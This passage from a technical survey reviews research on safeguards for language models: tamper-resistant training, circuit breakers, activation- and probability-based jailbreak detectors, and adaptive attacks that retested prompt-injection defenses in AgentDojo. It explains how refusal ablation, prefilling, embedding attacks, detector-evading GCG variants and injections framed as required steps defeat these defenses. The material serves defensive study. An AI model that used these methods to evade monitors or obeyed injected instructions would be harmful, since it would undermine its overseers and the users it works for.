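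At each step, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures L_TR on the copy, and uses the result to update the original. Computing the gradient through the whole simulated attack may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If the attack moves a weight from 2 to 5, the developer computes the gradient at 5 and applies it at 2. The next simulated attack starts from the updated weights.

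The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the harmful text. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the model learned to make this loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually held the simulated attacker back at every step. A second version of TAR, for refusals, trains the attacked model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

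"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training. Some were added after they broke earlier versions of the method. The paper claims that TAR resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

### Making harmful training backfire

SEAM allows the attacker to fine-tune the model but tries to make the result useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced it in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025). Its central loss, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set it out, is the cosine similarity between two gradients:

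L_SD = cos( ∇L_harm, ∇L_useful ).

L_harm is the model's loss on harmful answers and L_useful its loss on ordinary ones. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When an attacker takes a small training step of size η to lower L_harm, L_useful changes by about

−η · ‖∇L_harm‖ · ‖∇L_useful‖ · cos( ∇L_harm, ∇L_useful ).

If both gradients have length 5 and η is 0.01, the attacker's step also lowers the loss on ordinary answers by 0.25 when the cosine is 1, but raises it by 0.25 when the cosine is −1. In the second case, every gain on harmful requests makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM adds a term that raises the loss on harmful answers and another that trains the model to refuse.

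The formula holds only for small steps near the current weights, and an attacker could also train on ordinary text to repair the damage. Wang and his co-authors tested several adaptive attacks but did not test attacks aimed at a particular harmful task that also preserve the model's abilities, which they left to future work.

### Rerunning the tests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi's team tested TAR and an earlier defense, Representation Noising (RepNoise), on models that the defense teams had released. For RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues had trained a model so that its activations on harmful questions and answers resembled random noise at every layer. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Both defense teams had considered only attackers who fine-tune, and Qi's team also attacked only by fine-tuning.

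The original RepNoise evaluation involved no randomness, because the code did not shuffle the training examples. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, left everything else unchanged, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. With shuffling off, they reproduced the results Rosati's team had published, which were therefore accurate but covered only one ordering of the data.

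An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker who tries it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). An evaluation that runs the attack once will most likely record a failure.

The same thing happened with TAR when Qi and colleagues reran three of its original attacks with different random seeds. They tested the version that restricts knowledge useful for biological weapons, scored on WMDP-Bio. They also found that three other small changes could make the defenses look much less durable:

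- a different implementation of the fine-tuning program, with the same settings
- slightly different fine-tuning settings
- a different prompt template for the test questions.

For TAR, one of the new configurations changed the attack's learning-rate schedule, and another also replaced the forget set with the retain set of biology text. The prompt template does not affect the attack. A defense whose apparent success depends on the template may have changed how the model responds to one prompt format without removing the underlying knowledge.

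Tamirisa's team asked Qi's team to test a second version of the released TAR model, and most of the TAR results are for that model. The TAR paper's claims also differ between versions. Qi's team quotes a claim of resistance to 5,000 steps and 28 attacks, but the claim in the version of the paper described above is for hundreds of steps and 26 attacks, and is probably the later one. Rosati's team had already acknowledged that high learning rates could defeat RepNoise.

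Qi and colleagues accept that the defenses may still make attacks harder. They recommend narrower claims, like the safe rating that certifies 15 minutes of resistance to an expert with common burglary tools. Sarah Zhang also tested TAR in her MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which Kuo and colleagues cite as further evidence that simple variations in fine-tuning can defeat it.

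### TamperBench

By 2026, researchers had proposed dozens of defenses against tampering, but they tested them with different attacks and measures, so their results varied widely. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), papers on new defenses often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in other researchers' tests even the best defenses lasted only several hundred.

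TamperBench applies the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth alters its internal representations. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer choices, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that complied with harmful requests but had lost nearly all their ability to answer questions. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

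For every model, at least one attack worked well. The most effective was usually jailbreak-tuning, which hides a small amount of harmful data, here 2% of the training data, among harmless examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone also tended to make models more harmful.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses. Hossain and colleagues rank Triplet, which changes how the model represents harmful requests, as the leading defense. It lowered average harmfulness across the malicious attacks from 0.77 to 0.52, and the model kept its MMLU-Pro score of 0.44. But under the most effective attack, harmfulness fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. Triplet's harmfulness score also rose considerably when the attacker could accept a 20% loss on MMLU-Pro instead of 10%. The average indicates how much trial and error an attacker may need. The worst case matters more for a model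 that anyone can download, because one person who removes the safeguard can share the result.

TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness more, by 0.21, but it scored only 0.16 on MMLU-Pro before any attack. That reduction implies a worst-case harmfulness score of 0.67, although the study also claims that every model with more than a billion parameters exceeded 0.77. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may come from lost ability, since a model that answers most questions badly will probably also give less specific and convincing answers to harmful ones.

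### Attacks without fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune a protected model, since a model that refuses may still have the knowledge to answer. They removed the refusal direction from the weights of one layer at a time. They also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary refusal training alone, with SEAM added, and with TAR added. For each harmful request, they tried 96 edits (32 layers at three strengths) and counted the attack as successful if any edited model gave a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates on three collections of harmful requests.

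| Collection | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Refusal training only | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Refusal training only | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Refusal training only | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
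| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Ablation raised the success rate against SEAM from 2% to 73% on BeaverTails and from 1% to 93% on HarmBench. On AdvBench and HarmBench, SEAM made almost no difference to this attack.

Counting the best of 96 attempts favors the attacker, but SEAM also failed against far fewer attempts. A single edit, chosen for its success on other requests, worked on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, one edit chosen this way worked on only 8% of requests, but five edits worked on 90%.

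SEAM's self-destruction depends on the attacker following the gradient of the harmful loss, which ablation does not use. After ablation, the protected model answered harmful requests and remained capable, scoring 61.5% on MMLU compared with 63.0% before.

TAR held up better, but the study's tables give conflicting figures for how much. The figure for ablation on HarmBench is 33% in the table above and 77% in two others, although all three should count the best of the same 96 edits. The 33% is hard to believe because five edits picked at random already succeeded on 52% of the requests, and trying more edits cannot lower that share. The tables also differ, by smaller amounts, for TAR on AdvBench (62% or 68%) and for SEAM on BeaverTails with a one-billion-parameter Llama model (23%, 38% or 43%). TAR's advantage also depends on the model, since ablation succeeded on 76% of BeaverTails requests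 against a small Gemma model with TAR.

Kuo and colleagues trained these SEAM and TAR models themselves, so some of the weaknesses may come from how they trained the models rather than from the methods. They also used the refusal version of TAR, which Qi's team had not tested because Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only marginal success with it.

Whether ablation refutes the original claims depends on how one reads the threat models. Tamirisa and colleagues define tampering as any direct change to the weights, which includes ablation, but limit their study to fine-tuning. The ablation result does not contradict their measurements, but it shows that resistance to fine-tuning is not enough to keep an open-weight model safe, because an attacker will choose whichever method is easiest. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of three other open-weight models, makes the same argument and notes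 that manipulating prompts or internal representations takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

### Training against ablation

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates ablation during training. The developer computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most probable. Training then minimizes

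−γ₁ · log L_harm(θ̃) + γ₂ · L_refuse(θ),

where θ̃ stands for the weights after that ablation. The first term makes harmful answers less probable in the ablated model, and the second trains the original model to refuse. As in TAR, the developer computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

On the small Gemma model, ART lowered the success rate of ablation on BeaverTails from 93% to 49% when added to ordinary refusal training, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the rate from 99% to 65% but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR left success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for ablation. (These Llama figures come from a different automated judge and are not comparable with those in the table.)

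The tests of ART used the same kind of ablation as its training, which removes one direction from one layer. An attacker could instead remove the direction from every layer, as Arditi's team did, or remove several independent directions. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that no defense they tested reduced attack success to the level seen without an attack. They conclude that durable safety will require removing harmful knowledge from the model, which is also the aim of filtering training data.

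### The cost to ordinary usefulness

Resistance to tampering is easy to achieve if the model does not have to remain useful. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that replacing the weights with noise would be enough. A safeguard's quality therefore depends partly on how much usefulness the model loses.

TAR substantially reduces a model's general ability. Its developers reported that MMLU accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, according to Hossain and colleagues. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0% with refusal training only, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. In TamperBench, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 0.44 to 0.16, partly because the TAR model often wrote out an answer when the prompt asked for a letter. A more lenient grader raised its score to 0.24. The test had only 140 questions, but the remaining gap is too large to be sampling error.

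SEAM and TAR also made the models refuse harmless requests slightly more often. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 0.1% to 2.6% with SEAM and to 2.4% with TAR. On the small Gemma model, ART raised the rate from 0% to 11% when added to ordinary refusal training, but lowered it from 13.5% to 5% when added to TAR.

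## Defenses that act on a language model's internal representations

Refusal training leaves a model able to write harmful text, so some newer defenses change or monitor the activations that accompany harmful requests and answers. The best-known of these, circuit breakers, limited most automated attacks to single-digit success rates when it first appeared, but later attacks reached a 100% success rate.

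### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tune a model so that its activations change as soon as it starts to write something harmful. They use one set of harmful texts and a retain set of ordinary conversations. For harmful text x, the loss is

L_break = max( 0, cos( h₀(x), h(x) ) ),

where h₀ is the original model's activation and h is the new one. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). The new model starts with the same activation, so the cosine is 1. If training turns the activation to (4, 3), the cosine falls to 0.96, and at (4, −3) it reaches 0. Beyond a right angle the loss stays at 0, so training doesn't push the activation any further.

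For text y from the retain set, a second loss keeps the activations where they were:

L_retain = ‖ h(y) − h₀(y) ‖₂.

At step t of T, training minimizes

α(1 − t/2T) · L_break + α(t/2T) · L_retain.

At the start of training, only the loss on harmful text has any weight, and by the last step the two losses are weighted equally. The method resembles RMU, which pushes activations toward one random direction. When Zou and colleagues tried a loss of that kind on their own data, training did not converge.

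Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, which makes it hard to collect the activations it produces when giving a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many examples, leaving only the harmful answers to train on. They also added refusals to the retain set so the model would keep refusing.

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" argues that its defense doesn't need to anticipate particular attacks, because any successful attack has to make the model produce harmful output, and the training disrupts the activations behind that output. Adversarial training had not generalized this way. Against a version of Mistral 7B trained to resist GCG, that attack succeeded 7.8% of the time, but PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 59.9% of the time.

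The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench. Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
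| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Shifting activations along refusal directions | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Average of all ten settings tested | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Scores on standard tests of ability fell by less than 1%. Mistral refused 3.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and Llama 3 refused 6.2%, up from 2.2%.

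The evaluation covered many attacks, but none was designed specifically to defeat circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues also found that when they trained a model on a single category of harm, it resisted other categories well only if they were similar to that one. The activations behind harmful output are therefore not all alike, and an attacker might produce harmful text through activations that the training never covered.

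### Attacks on the input embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer processes it. Someone typing text can choose only among the embeddings of existing tokens, but an attacker who has the weights can set these numbers directly to any values. Gradient search then works much as it does on images, except that the attacker has no perturbation budget.

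An unlimited attack should nearly always succeed, yet Zou and colleagues reported success rates of only 15.7% and 9.6% against two models with circuit breakers. Athalye and colleagues listed the failure of an unlimited attack as a warning sign of masked gradients. The attack also succeeded less than 100% of the time against the two models without circuit breakers, which suggests that it was weak to begin with.

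Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to it:

- They used only the sign of the gradient at each step, because the original optimizer was very sensitive to its learning rate.
- They started the search from a meaningful sentence. The original attack started from a row of x's, and the models tended to write the intended opening words and then more x's.
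- They had the model answer after every fifth step, 20 times per request, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3 without extra computation. Adding the third change raised it to 100% on both models. Schwinn and Geisler did not tune the settings.

Counting the best of 20 answers gives an automated judge more chances to wrongly call an answer harmful. The two researchers checked 20 answers by hand and found one such mistake, but other answers to the same request were harmful.

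The same attack refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand attacks on the embeddings, but it doesn't show a weakness specific to them, since it also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. The result matters little for a company that keeps its weights secret, because users can send only text, and both teams call the threat model unrealistically strong in that setting. The threat model is realistic for an open-weight model, although an attacker with the weights can also undo circuit breaking by fine-tuning, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

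### Attacks in ordinary text

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave human testers only a chat window, so they could not see the model's probabilities or write the beginning of its answer. Most testers had worked on at least three leading language models before those models were released. Up to three testers independently tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had 30 minutes per request. An attack counted as a success only if it passed a human reviewer and then an automated judge.

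The testers got harmful answers from Cygnet on 70.4% of the requests. In the original evaluation, every ordinary-text attack on Cygnet had a 0% success rate. Successful conversations took an average of 16.5 minutes.

Li and colleagues also tested three open-weight defenses, including Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, against people and six automated attacks. People's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the automated attacks, even when a request counted as broken if any of the six succeeded. People also broke Cygnet more often than the ordinary circuit-breaker model, although Cygnet had looked more robust in automated tests. The defense that does better against automated attacks may therefore not be the one that better resists people.

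Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations. More than 91% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, so they strictly fall outside the original threat model, but a chat product that allows only one message would be of little use. The experiment also didn't restrict testers to one turn, so it doesn't separate the effect of human skill from that of longer conversations.

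Earlier attacks on RMU had mostly required access to the weights or activations, so it was unclear whether RMU would protect a model that users could reach only through chat. Nathaniel Li, who had helped introduce RMU, and colleagues turned 43 WMDP-Bio questions into open-ended ones and had testers without technical training in biosecurity work on them for a total of 240 hours. The testers recovered answers to 25.6 percentage points more of the questions than the six automated attacks combined. Users can therefore recover some of the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove just by talking to the model.

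In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defenses, including circuit breakers, and reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench with reinforcement learning. In this attack, a language model proposes text, receives a score for how well it worked, and updates its weights to propose better text. This result is the clearest refutation of the original claim because the attack needs neither altered embeddings nor a human tester. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computation and did not try to measure how much effort a break takes, so circuit breakers may still be a useful obstacle.

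They classify circuit breakers as a defense that trains on existing attacks. That description doesn't fit well, since Zou and colleagues trained on harmful text rather than examples of jailbreaks. Overfitting to known attacks is therefore unlikely to explain this failure.

### JBShield

Other defenses leave the model's weights alone and inspect its activations for signs of a jailbreak. JBShield, which Shenyi Zhang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, looks for two concepts. Its "toxic" direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and its "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks from the same harmful requests made openly. For a prompt p, it computes

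s_toxic = cos( h(p) − h̄_harmless, v_toxic ),
s_jailbreak = cos( h(p) − h̄_harmful, v_jailbreak ).

Here h(p) is the activation at the last token, the bars mark averages over example prompts, and each v is one of the two directions. JBShield computes the two scores at different layers and flags the prompt only if both reach their thresholds. An openly harmful request should reach only the first threshold, and the model can refuse it without JBShield.

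Derya and Sunar (2026) write in *Revisiting JBShield* that JBShield's developers reported a 0% success rate for adaptive versions of GCG on Llama 3 8B but did not describe the attack's objective in detail or publish its code.

The detector's flaw is that it requires both scores to be high, so an attacker has to lower only one. If both thresholds are 0.3, for example, a jailbreak with scores of 0.6 and 0.7 sets off the detector, but one with scores of 0.2 and 0.9 does not.

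Derya and Sunar worked toward their attack in stages, first searching for text that suppressed the refusal direction. The resulting prompts made the model comply, but JBShield caught nearly all of them, and at most 6.1% succeeded. They then ignored refusal and tried only to evade the detector. Lowering the jailbreak score took just a few steps but produced no harmful answers. Lowering the toxic score instead raised the success rate to 50%, although many prompts that passed the detector still failed to get a harmful answer.

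Their final attack, JB-GCG, combines the two aims by minimizing

R(p) + s_toxic²,

where R(p) stands for how strongly the prompt triggers refusal. The square matters because its slope is 2·s_toxic. At a score of 0.5 the slope is 1, while at 0.05 it is only 0.1, so once the prompt is nearly past the detector, the search concentrates on refusal.

In its best configuration, JB-GCG produced a candidate prompt for 88 of 100 requests and succeeded on 47 of those 88 (53.4%). The toxic score never reached its threshold, and although the jailbreak score always did, this did not affect the outcome. The attack still worked when Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples, with success rates between 43.6% and 64.1%.

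JBShield also has a second stage, which adds the toxic direction to the activations when it detects the toxic concept and subtracts the jailbreak direction when it detects the jailbreak concept. The two corrections work independently, so the high jailbreak score still triggered the subtraction, which reduced the best attack success rate to 30.7%.

### The rebuilt detector

Derya and Sunar noticed that JB-GCG prompts produced an unusual activation pattern. At the layer the attack targeted, their activations fell between those of harmless and harmful prompts, and by the last layer they had moved toward those of harmful prompts. JBShield checks each concept at a single layer, so it could not detect this pattern.

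Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint f. RTV then computes how far f is from typical harmless prompts and, separately, from typical harmful ones:

d(f) = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ).

μ is the average fingerprint of a group, and Σ describes how its 15 numbers vary together. With a single number, this is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If harmless prompts averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt at 0.05 would have a distance of 3. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs about 30 from each family of attacks and has to know which family it is facing.

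RTV caught all 164 JB-GCG prompts with its threshold set for 5% false alarms. This test was static because Derya and Sunar had designed those prompts to evade JBShield and then used them to work out what RTV should detect. RTV also caught every prompt from five of the nine standard attacks tested, but only 88% of those from GCG, 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR, compared with 98%, 97% and 77% for JBShield. PAIR generates natural-sounding requests whose activations resemble those of harmless ones.

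The two researchers also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. Their best attempt succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as JB-GCG did against JBShield.

There are reasons to doubt the 7%. The attack's loss includes a term meant to pull the prompt toward the harmless group, which the study prints as

λ / ( d² + ε ),

with λ = 0.1 and a tiny ε. At a distance of 1 this term is 0.1, and at a distance of 10 it is 0.001. Minimizing it therefore pushes the prompt away from the harmless group and makes it easier to detect. This may be only a misprint, and the code is not yet public. If Derya and Sunar ran the formula as printed, though, the attack was working against itself.

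Their explanation for RTV's resistance is also questionable. They argue that an attacker has to move away from the refusal direction to jailbreak the model but toward it to look harmless. But the jailbreak string that Arditi and colleagues studied lowered the activation along this direction to about the level of a harmless request, which suggests that the two aims are largely compatible. RTV may still be hard to evade at all 15 positions at once, but the published attack is weak evidence that it is.

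Derya and Sunar tested only one model, and the attacks they designed against RTV could only add text to a request. Other researchers have evaded monitors that read activations directly. They did this by optimizing for a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations at the same time.

### LADE

LADE (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*) uses the probabilities a model gives to its possible first words instead of the model's inner activations. These probabilities contain more information than whether the model is about to begin with "Sorry". LADE is a useful comparison because its developers published a large drop in its performance.

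For every token v, Lee and colleagues compare its average probability as the first token after harmful and after harmless requests:

Δ(v) = | μ_harmful(v) − μ_harmless(v) |.

LADE keeps the 500 tokens with the largest differences. A request's fingerprint is its probabilities for these tokens, scaled to add up to 1. LADE measures the fingerprint's average distance to the five most similar fingerprints in a reference set of harmful requests and blocks the request if that distance is small enough. RTV instead looks for prompts that resemble neither group.

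On Llama 3 8B, LADE correctly classified an average of 96.9% of harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests, compared with 94.7% for the best of three separately trained guard models. LADE caught every GCG prompt. PAIR was again the hardest attack to detect, and LADE caught 78% of its prompts.

Lee and colleagues then gave GCG a second objective of pushing the fingerprint beyond LADE's threshold. The attacker knew every part of the defense. The number of harmful prompts LADE detected fell from all 50 to 24. Four guard models did worse under equivalent attacks with the same budget. The best caught 11 prompts and the others at most one each. The team attributes the difference to guard models being separate from the model under attack, so an attacker can evade them without affecting the answer. To evade LADE, the attacker must change the first-word probabilities of the same model that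 has to give the harmful answer.

These figures include every prompt that passes the filter, whether or not the model then answers it harmfully, so the attack success rate could be lower than 52%. But the search ran for only 200 steps, a third of the limit in the attack on RTV, and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

The team also tried to repair LADE by adding the fingerprints of AutoDAN prompts that had evaded it to its reference set. Detection of other AutoDAN prompts rose from 42% to 93.5%, while false alarms on harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. They then reran the adaptive attack, taking the repair into account, and the repaired version's detection rate fell from 96% to 48%. The original version's rate fell to 24% in this comparison, although it had fallen only to 48% in the first test. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

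## Twelve language-model defenses retested, and AI agents that write attacks

By 2025, most papers on language-model defenses tested them with fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs on small budgets. In the October 2025 study that broke circuit breakers, Nasr and colleagues also attacked eleven other defenses, choosing and adapting an attack for each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although most of the originally reported success rates were near zero.

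Two of the defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection, using AgentDojo for eight of them. AgentDojo simulates an office in which an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) reads messages, files and calendar entries for a user. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, such as emailing a stranger.

### Four kinds of defense

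Prompting defenses change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model has stopped following it. RPO uses gradients to find text that, when added to the prompt, blocks a collection of known jailbreaks.

Other defenses train the model on attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which the study groups with circuit breakers, fine-tune the model on examples of prompt injection so that it learns to ignore instructions contained in the data it processes.

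Filters leave the model unchanged and add a second model that reads incoming text and flags anything suspicious. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary filter.

The last two defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text must have distracted it, so Data Sentinel flags the text as an injection. MELON runs the agent twice. Suppose a user asks who is attending a meeting, and the calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email a stranger. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's question with a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent emails the stranger in both runs, the user's question can't be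 the cause, so the instruction must have come from the calendar.

### Four kinds of attacker

All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, and uses the best attempts to write the next ones.

Because gradient search is unreliable for text, the team used a gradient attack, GCG, only against RPO.

The reinforcement-learning attack that broke the circuit breakers defense uses a language model without safety training. The model receives the methods section of the paper describing the defense and revises each proposed attack over five rounds before training updates its weights.

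The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts and asks a language model, whose weights stay fixed, to write variations on some of them. A second language model grades each result from 1 to 10. The grades separate better failed attempts from worse ones, so the search can improve before it first succeeds. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

For the human attack, the team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool use after each submission, but they didn't know which defense, if any, they were facing.

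Automated scores can mislead attackers as well as defenders. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times. This worked because language models tend to continue a repetition, so the higher score didn't show whether the defense worked.

### How the defenses failed

AgentDojo's fixed attack had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search attack raised them above 95%. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient attack on RPO.

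Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Other injections read like ordinary office notes, so a filter can't block them without also blocking genuine notes. The search attack used each filter's confidence score to look for text that fooled both the filter and the agent, as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors in 2017. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, it succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against PIGuard.

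MELON's secret gave little protection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defense, because some injections happened to work in the first run but not in the second. An attacker who knew how MELON worked could raise the success rate to 95% with injections that took effect only when the agent wasn't summarizing. For Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to redefine the terms of the user's task instead of telling the model to ignore it. The model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

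The next table shows the AgentDojo results for two of the four models tested. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks done | GPT-5 Mini, search | GPT-5 Mini, tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
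| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

The contrast between 1% and 95% makes Spotlighting look more effective on the old test than it was. In the study's breakdown, the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already resists injections. On Gemini, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even a static evaluation would have shown almost no benefit.

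The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so it can't be used to measure what a defense adds to that model. The search attack can be used for this, because it succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense. With Spotlighting it succeeded in 47%, and with 80 scenarios, a gap of 28 points is unlikely to be chance. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses offered no improvement over an undefended model, which fits the Gemini results but not this one. They believe that running several searches per scenario would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they haven't shown it.

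### People against the search attack

The team could compare the contestants with the search attack in 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, while in each of the 29 at least one contestant succeeded.

This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people may have tried a scenario that the search attacked only once. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions also failed, and fewer than 1% of those against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting worked. The contest is good evidence that successful attacks exist in all 29 scenarios, but much weaker evidence that a typical skilled person beats the search.

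Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates for different defenses aren't always comparable, because they followed each defense's original tests where they could. They allowed the attacker plenty of computation, but many attacks succeeded with little. Among successful searches, the median number of queries was about 14 against Gemini with Spotlighting and 110 against MELON on GPT-5 Mini.

They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. The table supports this for PIGuard, which blocked the fixed attack completely but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. It gives much less support for PromptGuard and Model Armor, which hardly reduced the attack's success on Gemini.

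### Agents that attack image-classifier defenses

A program carried out most of these attacks, but people still had to choose the attack and decide how to score it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the whole job for image-classifier defenses. An agent receives a defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image, and has to return 1,000 altered images. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

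The benchmark has two parts. The team built the first by searching more than 600,000 papers and narrowing them down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defenses and had public code. They could not get most of that code to run within a few hours, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The second part consists of 24 defenses from a self-study course, whose creators took them from the research literature and rewrote them to be short and easy to analyze.

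| Agent's model | Course exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the first version of the paper, by the same five researchers (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That version gives three different scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real defenses: 13%, 6 of 51 (12%) and 9 of 51 (18%, which it rounds down to 17%).

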